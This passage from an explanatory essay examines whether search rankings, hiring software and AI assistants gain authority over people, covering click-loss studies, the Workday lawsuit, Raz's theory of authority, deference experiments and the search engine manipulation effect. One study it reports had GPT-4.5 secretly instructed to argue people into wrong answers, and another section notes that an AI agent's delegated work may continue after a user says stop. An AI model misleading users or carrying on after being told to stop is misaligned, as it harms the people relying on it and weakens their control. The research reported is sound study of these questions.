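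During the experiment Google changed the code of its pages and the extension stopped recognising the overviews, so it hid only 51% of them overall. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much the overviews reduce clicks, but it could also have missed a benefit to users. The people in the AI Mode group hadn't chosen to use it, and people who do choose it may like it better.

The loss looks much smaller in data from Wikipedia. Google turned on AI Overviews by default in the US in May 2024, but not in Germany or France that year. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) compares search-engine visits to English articles with those to the German and French versions of the same articles. Search Engine Journal's *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* reports that English articles lost about 5%, or roughly 100 million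 visits a month. An earlier version of the paper, based on daily page views, put the loss at about 15%.

Google objects that Wikipedia's data combine traffic from all search engines, so they can't isolate the effect of Google's overviews. Yoganarasimhan answers that other search engines send little of the traffic and that the fall coincides with the introduction of the overviews. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and since the estimate has already shrunk by two thirds, it may change again.

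A 5% loss and the experiment's 38% drop could both be right, because the 38% applies only to searches with an overview. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic came from the US, and many American searches produced no overview. If a third of American searches produced one, which is a guess, a 38% drop in traffic from those searches would reduce the total by 0.4 × 0.33 × 38%, or about 5%.

Google maintains that people love AI search and that it sends more traffic to websites than ever. The experiments don't refute the second claim by themselves, because total traffic could grow if people searched more, even while each search produced fewer clicks. The new features are also a significant source of visitors for some websites. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, reports on a site that estimated the figure by opting out of the features.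 Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out, which would reduce the net benefit.

Generated answers also change which websites appear. WashU (2026) reports an audit of 55,393 searches on trending topics in March and April 2026. Generated overviews appeared for 13.7% of all the searches, but for nearly 65% of those phrased as questions. Almost 30% of the domains they cited were not on the first page of ordinary results, so some lower-ranked sites gain a new way to be seen. However, in the browsing data analysed in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked a cited source in only 1% of visits to pages with an overview.

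### When many employers use the same screen

A publisher that Google ranks low can look for readers on other sites, and a job applicant whom an employer's software ranks low can apply elsewhere, though this may not help if the next employer uses the same software. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) studies the effects of "algorithmic monoculture", in which many employers or lenders rely on one algorithm.

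Suppose 1,024 people apply to the same ten employers, each of which rejects half of them. If the employers decide independently, the chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, so on average one applicant is rejected everywhere. If all ten use the same screen with the same cut-off, they reject the same 512 people, or 50%. Each employer rejects 512 people in both cases, but a rejected applicant has a real chance elsewhere only if the employers decide independently.

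Kleinberg and Raghavan show that employers can lose too, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. If two recruiters at different companies each recognise an exceptional applicant 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, the chance that at least one recognises her is 1 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 91%. A program that recognises her 75% of the time is better than either recruiter, but if both companies use it, the chance that at least one recognises her falls to 75%. Each company might sensibly buy the program, even though together they would then overlook more good people.

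Real recruiters don't decide independently, since many look for the same degrees and job titles, so more than 0.1% of applicants would be rejected everywhere even without any software. Companies that share software may also set it up differently, in which case fewer than 50% would be rejected everywhere. But a shared screen can also help applicants. In Peng and Garg's model (*Monoculture in Matching Markets*, 2024), it gets more of them into their first-choice job, because when one employer likes an applicant, others usually do too.

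#### Mobley v. Workday

A central question in *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in a federal court in California, is how similar employers' screens are in practice. Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has disabilities, sued the company in 2023. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), he says that employers using Workday's tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours.

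Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let other claims go ahead, as ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* explains. The plaintiffs now have to show that the tools put protected groups at a disadvantage, whatever Workday intended. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed people to join a collective claim about age, and more than 15,000 have done so. Workday had warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

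In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to certify much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday applied a common screening logic across its customers. They calculate that rejections of Black applicants differed from the expected number by more than 18 standard deviations, and those of women by more than 15, according to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. They also point to rejections that arrived at night and at weekends, which suggests that no human had read the applications.

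A difference of 18 standard deviations is almost certainly not due to chance, but it can be small. With a million applicants in each of two groups and a rejection rate of about 90%, a gap of less than one percentage point would be that many standard deviations. The figure also doesn't show what caused the gap. Workday's own bias tests might help explain it, but Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that Workday could keep the data from those tests confidential, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results.

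Workday opposed the larger classes on 10 November 2026 and asked Lin to break up the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments. The lawsuit concerns three features that two companies built, and each employer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. Workday says recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that applicants reported rejection or silence both from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence either way, because most job applications end in rejection or silence.

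The judge has not decided whether the software discriminates. She is due to hear both of Workday's requests on 9 March 2027. If the plaintiffs are right about the common logic, many employers have been using something close to a single screening process, whereas if Workday is right, those employers make different decisions despite buying software from the same company.

### The case for ranking systems

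Rankings can also help unknown work. *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* (Fortunato et al., 2006) found that popular sites received far less traffic than predicted by the theory that search engines make popular sites ever more popular. People search for many different things, and a little-known site may be the best result for an unusual query. Someone who writes only about vacuum cleaners for pet hair would once have needed a magazine editor's approval to reach readers across the country. The study is twenty years old, however, and a generated answer may satisfy such a query without sending the writer any readers.

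Human gatekeepers were biased too. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent about 5,000 invented applications to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applications with typically white names received 50% more calls than those with typically Black names. Software trained on such decisions may repeat their biases, but a company can change software more easily than the habits of hundreds of recruiters. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, used one company's records to compare ways of choosing whom to interview. An algorithm trained only on past hiring picked people who were more likely to be hired, but far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants. Another algorithm, which also gave extra credit to applicants about whom the company had little information, improved both the quality and the diversity of those chosen.

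Position bias would remain even if ranking were abolished. Nobody had ranked the economics papers in the weekly email by merit, yet the one at the top still did better. The organisers of a short list can spread this advantage by giving each reader a different random order, but a random order would be useless for a web search.

These points are good reasons to prefer ranking systems to the alternatives, but they don't refute premise 1, that a few systems select much of what people see and who succeeds. An author rejected by one publisher for a bad reason could try another with different prejudices, but a website has no substitute for Google of comparable size. For search, the premise is largely true of attention, and also of success for businesses that depend on visits to their websites. Where people can examine what they choose, as with songs and hotels, rank matters most among items of similar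 quality, and very good or very bad items can do better or worse than their rank alone would produce. The premise remains unproven for job applicants because nobody has established how many employers in effect use the same screen.

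## When relying on software becomes handing over authority

A publisher can lose most of its visitors when Google changes its ranking, even if none of those visitors gave Google any authority. They may just have clicked on whatever link was convenient. In premise 2, Harari makes the stronger claim that they defer to the software and thereby lose the ability to decide on their own.

One way to tell influence from authority is to look at what people do when they disagree. A supermarket sells more chocolate by putting it next to the till, but a shopper who dislikes chocolate doesn't take its position as a reason to think again, so the supermarket has only influence. Suppose a patient believes that a drug is harmless, reads the opposite in Google's top result and starts to doubt herself because Google ranked it first. She is treating Google as an epistemic authority. A recruiter who rejects an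 applicant because his score is below the cut-off, even though she still thinks he is good, is treating the score as a practical authority.

People can treat something as an authority without good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that political philosophers therefore distinguish legitimate authority from de facto authority, which a state has when people generally accept and obey it. Premise 2 is about de facto authority, since Harari expects people to defer whether or not they should. But it also matters whether they should, because it is often sensible to defer to a better-informed source.

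### Raz on when an authority is justified

The philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that people have a duty to always act on their own moral judgment, which would make any obedience illegitimate. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known reply. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". His answer, the service conception, is that an authority is justified if it helps people act on reasons they already have.

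Suppose a driver who is new to a city needs to get to a hospital quickly, and a navigation app gives her directions. Raz's account has three parts:

- The dependence thesis: directives should rest on reasons that already apply to the person, in this case her need to arrive soon.
- The normal justification thesis: she has reason to accept the directives as binding if she is likely to do better by following them than by working out for herself what her reasons require.
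- The pre-emption thesis: the directives replace her own reasons for choosing one street or another, so she does not weigh the two against each other.

The pre-emption thesis follows from the numbers, though it may look like an invitation to stop thinking. Suppose that at each fork the app picks the faster of two roads 95% of the time and the driver 70% of the time, and that their mistakes are independent. They will disagree at 32% of the forks, and the app will be right in 89% of those disagreements. If the driver overrules the app whenever they disagree, she will be right 70% of the time, the same as without it.

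A driver should still brake if her navigation app sends her into a river. Raz allows for this by saying that people should watch for cases where they clearly should override an authority, and otherwise not reconsider whether to obey it. Quigley, a critic of Raz, thinks this reasoning supports only an automatic habit of obeying that a person can break when necessary, which is weaker than pre-emption. The habit seems the better model for software users because it leaves them alert to dangers like the river.

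On Raz's account, authority also varies with the person and the subject. A taxi driver with twenty years' experience has less reason to follow the app than a newcomer does, and neither has reason to rely on it for medical advice. Raz's independence condition also excludes authority over matters where it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would choose himself, though he might still do better to choose his own friends.

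#### Whether software can meet the conditions

The normal justification thesis is about results, so a navigation app can meet it for some drivers. The dependence thesis is harder for a feed algorithm to meet. If X chose its weights to keep people on the platform as long as possible, a user who read whatever came first would be acting on X's reasons, which may not be her own.

People also need to know whether an authority is any good. In *Joseph Raz’s Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's requirement that people be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. The requirement seems useful for software, though demanding. A driver can check a navigation app's predicted arrival time against the clock, but someone who asks a chatbot whether a treaty was a mistake has nothing comparable to check.

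Some philosophers also doubt that giving good directions is enough to give someone authority. Stephen Darwall points out that a client may do better by following her financial adviser's instructions without owing the adviser obedience. Nathan Adams adds that an authority must be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with directing others. David Enoch holds that an authority must intend its directive to give someone a reason to act. On most views of software, an app has no such intention. It also can't accept responsibility, although the company that makes it can.

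Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, uses "authorities" to mean automated systems through which somebody exercises power over what people may know, what they may have and what options they get. He argues that if the designers effectively control a system, they hold the power. If the system has learned its own rules and works too fast for them to control, it may exercise power itself, and he thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT already do. But power is not authority in Raz's sense, because a robber with a gun has power without having authority. Most software is therefore better described as a source of advice, or as a tool through which a company or official exercises authority, than as a legitimate practical authority in its own right.

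### Shirky's algorithmic authority

In a 2009 post, the American writer Clay Shirky asked how groups come to accept software as an authority. P2P Foundation's *The emergence of algorithmic authority* reproduces much of the post. Shirky defined algorithmic authority as the decision to treat as authoritative an unmanaged process that extracts value from diverse, untrustworthy sources, with no human vouching for the result. His examples included PageRank and Wikipedia, though he admitted that Wikipedia is not algorithmic in the same way.

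Shirky thought this authority develops in steps. A process combines material that nobody has fully vetted and publishes the result without a manager's approval. It gives good results, so people come to trust it. Then they notice that their friends trust it too, and consulting it becomes the accepted way to answer a question. Madisonian's *Legal and Algorithmic Authority* quotes a passage in which he compares this to "due diligence". Someone who repeats a mistake from a source that everyone trusts gets less blame than someone who made it alone, so people have a reason to rely on the source even if they privately doubt it.

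Shirky placed sources on a spectrum from good enough to settle a bar bet to good enough for a dissertation defence, and thought most algorithmic authority in 2009 was nearer the bar bet. Harari's remark that the top results of a Google search define "truth" would put Google at the dissertation end, a claim Shirky did not make. Generated answers fit Shirky's definition of algorithmic authority even better than PageRank does, because software writes the answer as well as choosing the sources.

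The legal scholar Frank Pasquale objected that nobody can assess the accuracy of many kinds of knowledge. Shirky had called these gaps "epistemological potholes", and Pasquale replied that they might be "larger than the road itself", according to P2P Foundation's *Frank Pasquale’s Assessment of Algorithmic Authority*. He worried especially about news. His objection concerns the step where people come to trust a process because its results are good. If they can't tell whether the results are good, they may trust it only because other people do.

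### From a spam filter to Anna Karenina

A spam filter sorts a message before the recipient has seen it. She can overrule the filter by opening her spam folder and moving the message back, which takes a few seconds if she knows something is missing. If she doesn't know, she might miss a job offer and never find out. She bears the consequences of that error, and the sender can't overrule the filter at all. Even so, most people have good reason to leave the sorting to the filter, because they already want to avoid spam and would waste hours reading everything to catch the occasional mistake.

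A driver can overrule a navigation app by turning the wheel. She loses little time if she knows another way and perhaps an hour if she doesn't. If she follows the app the wrong way down a one-way street, she gets the fine. The app is usually an epistemic authority for her, because she relies on it to find the fastest route but decides for herself whether to take it. For a courier whose employer punishes her for leaving the route, the same directions are orders. The employer has practical authority over her and exercises it through the app.

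A searcher can easily overrule Google's choice of top result by scrolling down, but she has to recognise a better page when she sees it, and people often search for things they know little about. If the top page is wrong, Google can point out that it didn't write the page. That excuse is weaker for a generated answer, because Google's own software wrote it.

When a court uses software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a hearing, the judge can overrule the risk score but the defendant can't. People may blame the judge for ignoring a warning if she releases a man with a high score and he attacks somebody, but no one will know if she detains a man who would have harmed nobody. A judge who fears blame therefore has a stronger reason to follow high scores than low ones, and the defendant stays locked up if a high score is wrong.

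But judges don't necessarily obey the scores. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, studied Kentucky after a law made risk assessments compulsory in bail decisions. Judges changed how they set bail at first, but over time they returned to their old habits. The score was advice they could ignore. It would come close to being a practical authority if judges routinely followed it, or if they had to justify every departure from it but not agreement.

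Harari imagines Anna Karenina, the heroine of Tolstoy's novel, asking Siri whether to stay with her husband or elope with Count Vronsky. She can easily ignore the answer. But if she follows it, she may be unable to undo what she has done, and she, not Apple, will live with the result. Siri's advice might well have been better than her own choice, which ends very badly in the novel.

Raz's independence condition explains why Anna might still be wrong to leave the decision to Siri. The hospital is in the same place whoever chooses the route, but a marriage she keeps on Siri's advice differs from one she has chosen to keep. What is best for her also depends partly on what sort of life she decides to value, which Siri can't discover before she decides. She could ask Siri how divorce would affect her son, or what a friend might say, without giving up the decision.

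In his interview with Nautilus, Harari says that letting computers drive would be a very good idea and might prevent 90% of traffic accidents. But he objects to letting algorithms make the big personal decisions or tell people whom to vote for. He fears that if people do so, human life will no longer be a "drama of decision-making". He also fears that they will do so because the advice is good, and if he is right, better software would make the problem worse.

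### How readily people defer

In an early test of deference, Pan and colleagues (2007) secretly reversed some of the Google results they showed to students. They tracked the students' eyes to distinguish those who never looked at the lower links from those who read them and still preferred the top one. They interpreted the students' preference for high positions as trust in Google. But some of that preference was probably convenience, as it was for the economists who favoured the top paper in an unranked email.

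Experiments on advice can better separate trust from convenience, and they have found both too little trust and too much. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people who had seen a statistical model make mistakes were less willing to rely on its forecasts than on a human's, even when they had also seen it do better than the human. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to numerical advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The two findings are compatible if people start with considerable confidence in software and lose it quickly once they see an error.

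Recent studies of AI assistants fit this pattern. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which asks questions with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so the ball costs five cents, not ten. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the experimenters secretly controlled whether it was right. According to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’*, people accepted its correct answers 93% of the time and its wrong ones 80% of the time. The 13-point gap means they did some checking but caught few of the errors.

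#### When people stop saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether people still admit ignorance when an AI offers an answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that the web rarely mentions, so that the AI model would usually be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

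In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6%. Without AI, participants in a later experiment answered 28% of the questions correctly and rated their confidence at about 30 out of 100. With AI, they answered 10% correctly and their confidence rose to 76.

Financial incentives helped slightly. When participants gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, they consulted the AI less often and got 17% right. In the final experiment, the advice appeared whether or not participants asked for it, much as AI Overviews do. With this automatic advice and no money at stake, the share of questions people declined fell from 35% to 1%.

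These figures don't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because Marcoccia and colleagues picked questions their model would get wrong. More advanced models correctly answered most of the questions they tried. People who have found an assistant reliable on other subjects may also be reasonable to believe it about a film, particularly with ten cents at stake. The results are more worrying as evidence of what happens when an assistant is wrong, because its users became more confident and gave up the chance to say they didn't know.

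#### What happens when people learn that the adviser was wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from an adviser's record in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* In the first of their four experiments, 123 students answered questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. The adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer, but the students weren't told this. On the first four questions, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the group. The students saw the correct answer after each conversation.

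On the fifth question, the adviser always disagreed with the student's original answer. Among students whose adviser had always been right, 95% switched to its answer, compared with 61% of those whose adviser had been wrong four times in a row. The experimenters estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the fifth question was chosen to be one each student was unsure about. The students had therefore learned something from the adviser's record, though less than one might hope. They noticed that the bad adviser was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or misleading them on purpose.

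Without feedback, people did not learn to tell helpful advisers from unhelpful ones. Jones and colleagues report that, across the four experiments, people followed a helpful adviser 67% of the time and an unhelpful one 21% of the time when they got feedback. Without it, they followed the unhelpful adviser 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%. In the last experiment, which compared AI with human advisers and gave feedback, people followed the AI 83% of the time and the human advisers 65%.

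The setting was unusual, because most assistants aren't meant to talk people into a wrong answer about probability. But the difference feedback made is directly relevant to Placani's question of whether people can know which authorities deserve to be followed. A driver soon finds out if her app has sent her into a traffic jam, but a person who asks an assistant about history, diet or a career may not learn for years, if ever, that the answer was wrong, and so has little chance to adjust how much she trusts it.

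### Whether reliance destroys skill

Harari's best-known example of skill loss is the Google Maps user who no longer knows her own city. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory*, Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they navigated without it. When 13 of them were retested three years later, spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used GPS more in the meantime. The heavy users hadn't thought they had a poor sense of direction to begin with, which is some reason to think GPS use caused the decline. But 13 people is a very small sample, and a lower score on a spatial memory test doesn't show that someone no longer knows her city.

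The evidence about memory is more mixed. Sparrow, Liu and Wegner (2011), in *Google Effects on Memory*, asked people to type trivia into a computer. Those who believed the computer would save their entries remembered less than those who believed it would erase them. In another of their experiments, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers. Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated that experiment for *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments* and did not find the effect. Schooler and Storm (2021) found that people remember saved information less well, but only if they consider the saving reliable.

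Even if the effect of saving is real, it doesn't show that anyone's memory got worse. Someone who writes down a phone number and forgets it has used her memory for other things, and she could still learn the number if she lost the paper. People forgot when they had a reason to rely on the computer, which looks more like a choice about what to remember than damage.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People did better while they had the AI, but when they then had to work alone, they did significantly worse than people who hadn't had it and gave up more often. Liu suggests that AI had taught them to expect immediate answers.

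*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked a simulated assistant for more help when help cost less. It also reports that those who asked for help did worse once it was gone, especially if they had done less of the reasoning themselves. This comparison is weaker evidence than Liu's trials because people who found the puzzles hard may simply have asked more often. Still, the result suggests that someone who tries a puzzle before asking for a hint may lose little.

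Both experiments were short and mainly concerned failing to build a skill. A study of experienced doctors comes closer to the loss that Harari describes. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found growths that can become cancerous in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. If AI caused the fall, a few months of using it weakened a skill that these doctors had practised for years.

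None of these studies tested Harari's claim that people who rely on Google become less able to find information on their own. The claim is hard to test, partly because the alternatives to Google have changed. A 25-year-old who has never used a library's card catalogue can't have lost the skill, and she may be much better than her grandparents at comparing sources online.

### Whether people can take the decision back

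The main objection to Harari is that people who delegate a task are exercising authority. A company director who hires an accountant keeps her authority because she chose him, can check his work and can dismiss him. Raz makes a similar point in his answer to Wolff. A person can decide, on reflection, that she will do better in some area by following someone else's directions, and obeying them then expresses her own judgment. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, an engineer's essay about programming with AI, draws the line between delegating a task while "still owning the answer" and accepting the AI's output because there seems to be nothing left to check.

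This objection works against some of Harari's examples. A listener who lets Spotify choose her music can switch it off and put on a record. She hasn't lost any authority she would notice missing, and an afternoon of worse music does her little harm.

But the director can dismiss her accountant only if she can do the accounts herself or find another accountant. David Hume made a similar point about people who supposedly consent to a government by staying in the country. He compared them to a man who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. Staying on board doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. A publisher that depends on Google for its visitors is in something like this position, and so is a job applicant if most employers use the same screening software. The searcher is much better off, since she can switch to another search engine in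 seconds, although it may give her worse results.

Losing a skill can make it hard for people to take a decision back from software, even where there are alternatives. A doctor who has stopped noticing growths herself can switch off the AI, but her patients may be worse off if she does. She is also worse at judging whether the AI is right, so she may see no reason to switch it off. The experiments without feedback suggest that even people who have lost no skill can end up in this position, because they can't tell a good adviser from a bad one.

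Software that acts for people can also be hard to stop. An article from the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, points out that an AI agent may pass part of a task to another service, receive credentials that stay valid for hours and put work in a queue that it no longer controls. If a user asks her assistant to book an appointment and later tells it to stop, other companies' systems may carry on with the process she authorised, and she may have no way to end it.

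The evidence therefore supports premise 2 better as a claim about deference than as a claim about lost ability. People readily accept what software tells them, often when it is wrong, and become more careful mainly when they learn of its mistakes soon afterwards. Reliance can also weaken particular skills, as the trials with AI assistants show best. But Harari's argument depends on people losing their general ability to decide for themselves, including how to vote, and nobody has shown that getting worse at logic puzzles or navigation has that effect. Job applicants don't fit the premise, because it is employers who defer to the screening software.

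## Whether a ranking can change beliefs and votes

Someone who accepts an AI assistant's wrong answer about a film may be much harder to persuade about taxes or immigration. Premise 3 is that whoever controls ranking systems can steer what people believe and choose. The weakest version is that rankings change some people's opinions. A stronger version is that a ranking system's owner could use those changes for its own goal, and the strongest is that the owner could decide elections without anybody noticing.

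### The search engine manipulation effect

In 2015 the American psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleague Ronald Robertson published five experiments, with 4,556 participants, on whether the order of search results can change votes. They called what they found the search engine manipulation effect. Epstein (2023) reprints the paper in *America's Digital Shield*, his written testimony to a US Senate committee.

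In the first four experiments, Americans chose between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the rivals in Australia's 2010 election. Most participants knew almost nothing about either candidate. They read a short biography of each, said whom they would vote for, and then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine called Kadoodle. Everyone could see the same 30 real results, spread over five pages, but the order varied. One group saw the web pages most favourable to Gillard first and those most favourable to Abbott last. Another group saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. After searching, all participants again said whom they would vote for.

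In the first experiment, a quarter of the people in the biased groups showed some awareness of the bias. In the second, Epstein and Robertson disguised it by moving a result that favoured the other candidate up to fourth place. In the third, they moved such a result up to third place, and nobody showed any awareness of the bias. They used this last disguise again in a larger online experiment with people from all 50 US states.

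The fifth experiment took place in India during the 2014 national election. The participants were undecided voters who had not yet voted. They chose between three candidates they knew well: Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal and Narendra Modi.

| Experiment | Participants | Increase in supporters of the favoured candidate | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, no disguise | 102 | 48.4% | 22.1 |
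| San Diego, fourth result swapped | 102 | 63.3% | 27.9 |
| San Diego, third result swapped | 102 | 36.7% | 16.2 |
| United States, online | 2,100 | 37.1% | 18.6 |
| India, during the election | 2,150 | 10.6% | 3.6 |

### What a 37% shift means

Epstein and Robertson use a measure they call vote manipulation power:

vote manipulation power = (supporters after − supporters before) / supporters before

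In the American online experiment, the two biased groups had 1,400 members. Before searching, 701 of them preferred the candidate whom their results would favour, and afterwards 961 did. The number of supporters therefore rose by 37.1% (260/701), but their share of the two groups rose by only 18.6 percentage points, from about 50% to about 69%. The 37.1% figure does not mean that 37 in every 100 voters changed their minds. In India, the number of supporters rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150, an increase of 10.6% but only 3.6 percentage points.

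In *Watching the watchers*, the German computer scientist Katharina Zweig objects that the measure adds together the shifts towards rival candidates, although a real manipulator would favour only one. The 37% in the American online experiment combines Gillard's gain of about 25 votes per 100 people in the group whose results favoured her with Abbott's gain of about 13 in his. Zweig also notes that Gillard gained 6 votes per 100 in the control group, which suggests that she made a better impression whatever the order of the results.

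Allowing for those 6 votes helps to isolate the effect of the ranking, which was then about 18 points for Gillard and 19 for Abbott. The order of the results therefore had a large effect in this experiment, about the same size for both candidates, but only about half as large as the 37% suggests.

Zweig's objection is more serious when there are three candidates. She imagines three groups of 600 people, in which each candidate starts with 200 supporters and the favoured candidate ends with 420. The measure would be 110%. That is possible as growth in a candidate's support, but Epstein and Robertson at one point describe the measure as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed, which cannot exceed 100%. Zweig thinks the clearest summary of the Indian result is that the ranking shifted between 2% and 4% of participants, depending on the candidate.

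The measure does have a sensible use in a two-person race. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a 2024 paper about the order of YouTube videos, explains that it equals the winning margin if the group was evenly divided at the start. Each person who changes sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so when one candidate rises from 50 to 68.5 votes, the other falls to 31.5 and the lead is 37 votes. By the same reasoning, a gain of 3.6 points in India could increase the favoured candidate's lead over any one rival by at most 7.2 points, still less than 10.6.

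Two other well-known numbers from the paper are weaker evidence than they seem. According to its summary, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by "20% or more". In India, the researchers reached about 20% only after removing 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They argued that a search engine could learn not to show biased results to such people. But they identified these people after seeing how they voted, and removing losses while keeping gains would make almost any campaign look effective. The other number, 80%, comes from moderate Republicans in the American online experiment, one of the most strongly affected of the many groups the researchers examined. Zweig compares this to throwing a die until a lucky run turns up.

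### The replication and the effect of warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them in the US, using the 2015 British election. Among participants who saw no warning, biased results increased the number of people supporting the favoured candidate by 39.0%, close to the earlier 37.1%. Since about half the participants could be expected to prefer that candidate at the start, this is a rise of roughly 20 percentage points.

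Some participants saw a banner above the results saying that the ranking was biased towards David Cameron or Ed Miliband, which reduced the increase to 22.1%. Others also saw a label beside each result showing whom it favoured. The labels led people to read further down the list and reduced the increase to 13.8%, or about 7 points. Only alternating the results between the candidates prevented the effect.

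Noticing the bias did not protect people who had received no warning. About 8% of them mentioned it, and the increase among these people was 67.9%, compared with 36.8% among the rest. Epstein and Robertson had seen a smaller difference in 2015 and suggested that people trust the ranking so much that they take a bias as confirmation that the favored candidate is better. People who read more of the pages may also have been more likely both to notice the bias and to be persuaded. More people probably noticed the bias than were counted, since Epstein and colleagues included only those who said that something had bothered them and used words such as "biased" or "slanted".

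Another of Epstein's experiments supports the idea that trust is part of the explanation. Participants first looked up simple facts, and the right answers appeared in random positions instead of at the top. Biased political results then influenced participants less. If people learn from thousands of factual searches that the top result is usually right, they may also trust it on questions that have no right answer, such as which candidate is best.

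The effect is well established. *Can biased search results change people’s opinions about anything at all?*, which extends the research beyond elections, cites 15 papers as full or partial replications.

### From the laboratory to an election

The experiments' effects were largest among people who didn't know the candidates, but few voters in real elections choose between two politicians they have never heard of. In the American online experiment, the increase was 38.7% among people who said they were unfamiliar with the candidates and 19.3% among those who said they knew them. It was smaller still in India, where nearly everyone knew the candidates.

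The bias was also extreme. In the British experiment, a participant had to get past 15 pages favouring one candidate to reach the first one favouring the other, and she could not type a new query. In a real election, a voter worried about hospitals can search for each candidate's record on them, and she will probably also hear about it from the news and from friends who disagree with her.

Participants voted again right after searching, so the experiments don't show whether they would have voted the same way a week later. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect might be temporary, but reply that a real manipulator would show people biased results for weeks or months, which might strengthen the effect. *The "multiple exposure effect" (MEE)*, a 2025 paper from Epstein's group, reports that repeated exposure to similarly biased content can produce larger and larger shifts, though in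 a real campaign people also hear the other side's case repeatedly.

To estimate how large a winning margin a search engine could overturn, Epstein and Robertson multiply the share of voters who are online by the share who are undecided and by their measure of manipulation power. With 80% online, 10% undecided and a manipulation power of 25%, the result is 2% of the vote. Zweig rejects this formula, but it is reasonable for two candidates because, as with Gillard and Abbott, each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two votes. The manipulation power is harder to establish. If it is 7.2%, the most that the Indian result would allow against a single rival, the margin falls to about 0.6% of the vote. Even that assumes that every undecided voter who is online looks up the candidates, sees the biased results and is still influenced by them on election day.

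A year later, *The power of Big Data to control the outcome of elections* (Epstein, 2016) made the much bolder claim that Google had "already been determining the outcomes of upwards of 25 percent" of the world's national elections. The figure appears to come from the share of national elections won by margins under 3%, which is about a quarter. But Google would have decided a close election only if its search results favoured the candidate who was otherwise going to lose, and by enough to make up the difference. An experiment with Kadoodle can't show that this happened, because it doesn't record what Google displayed.

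### What Google showed real users

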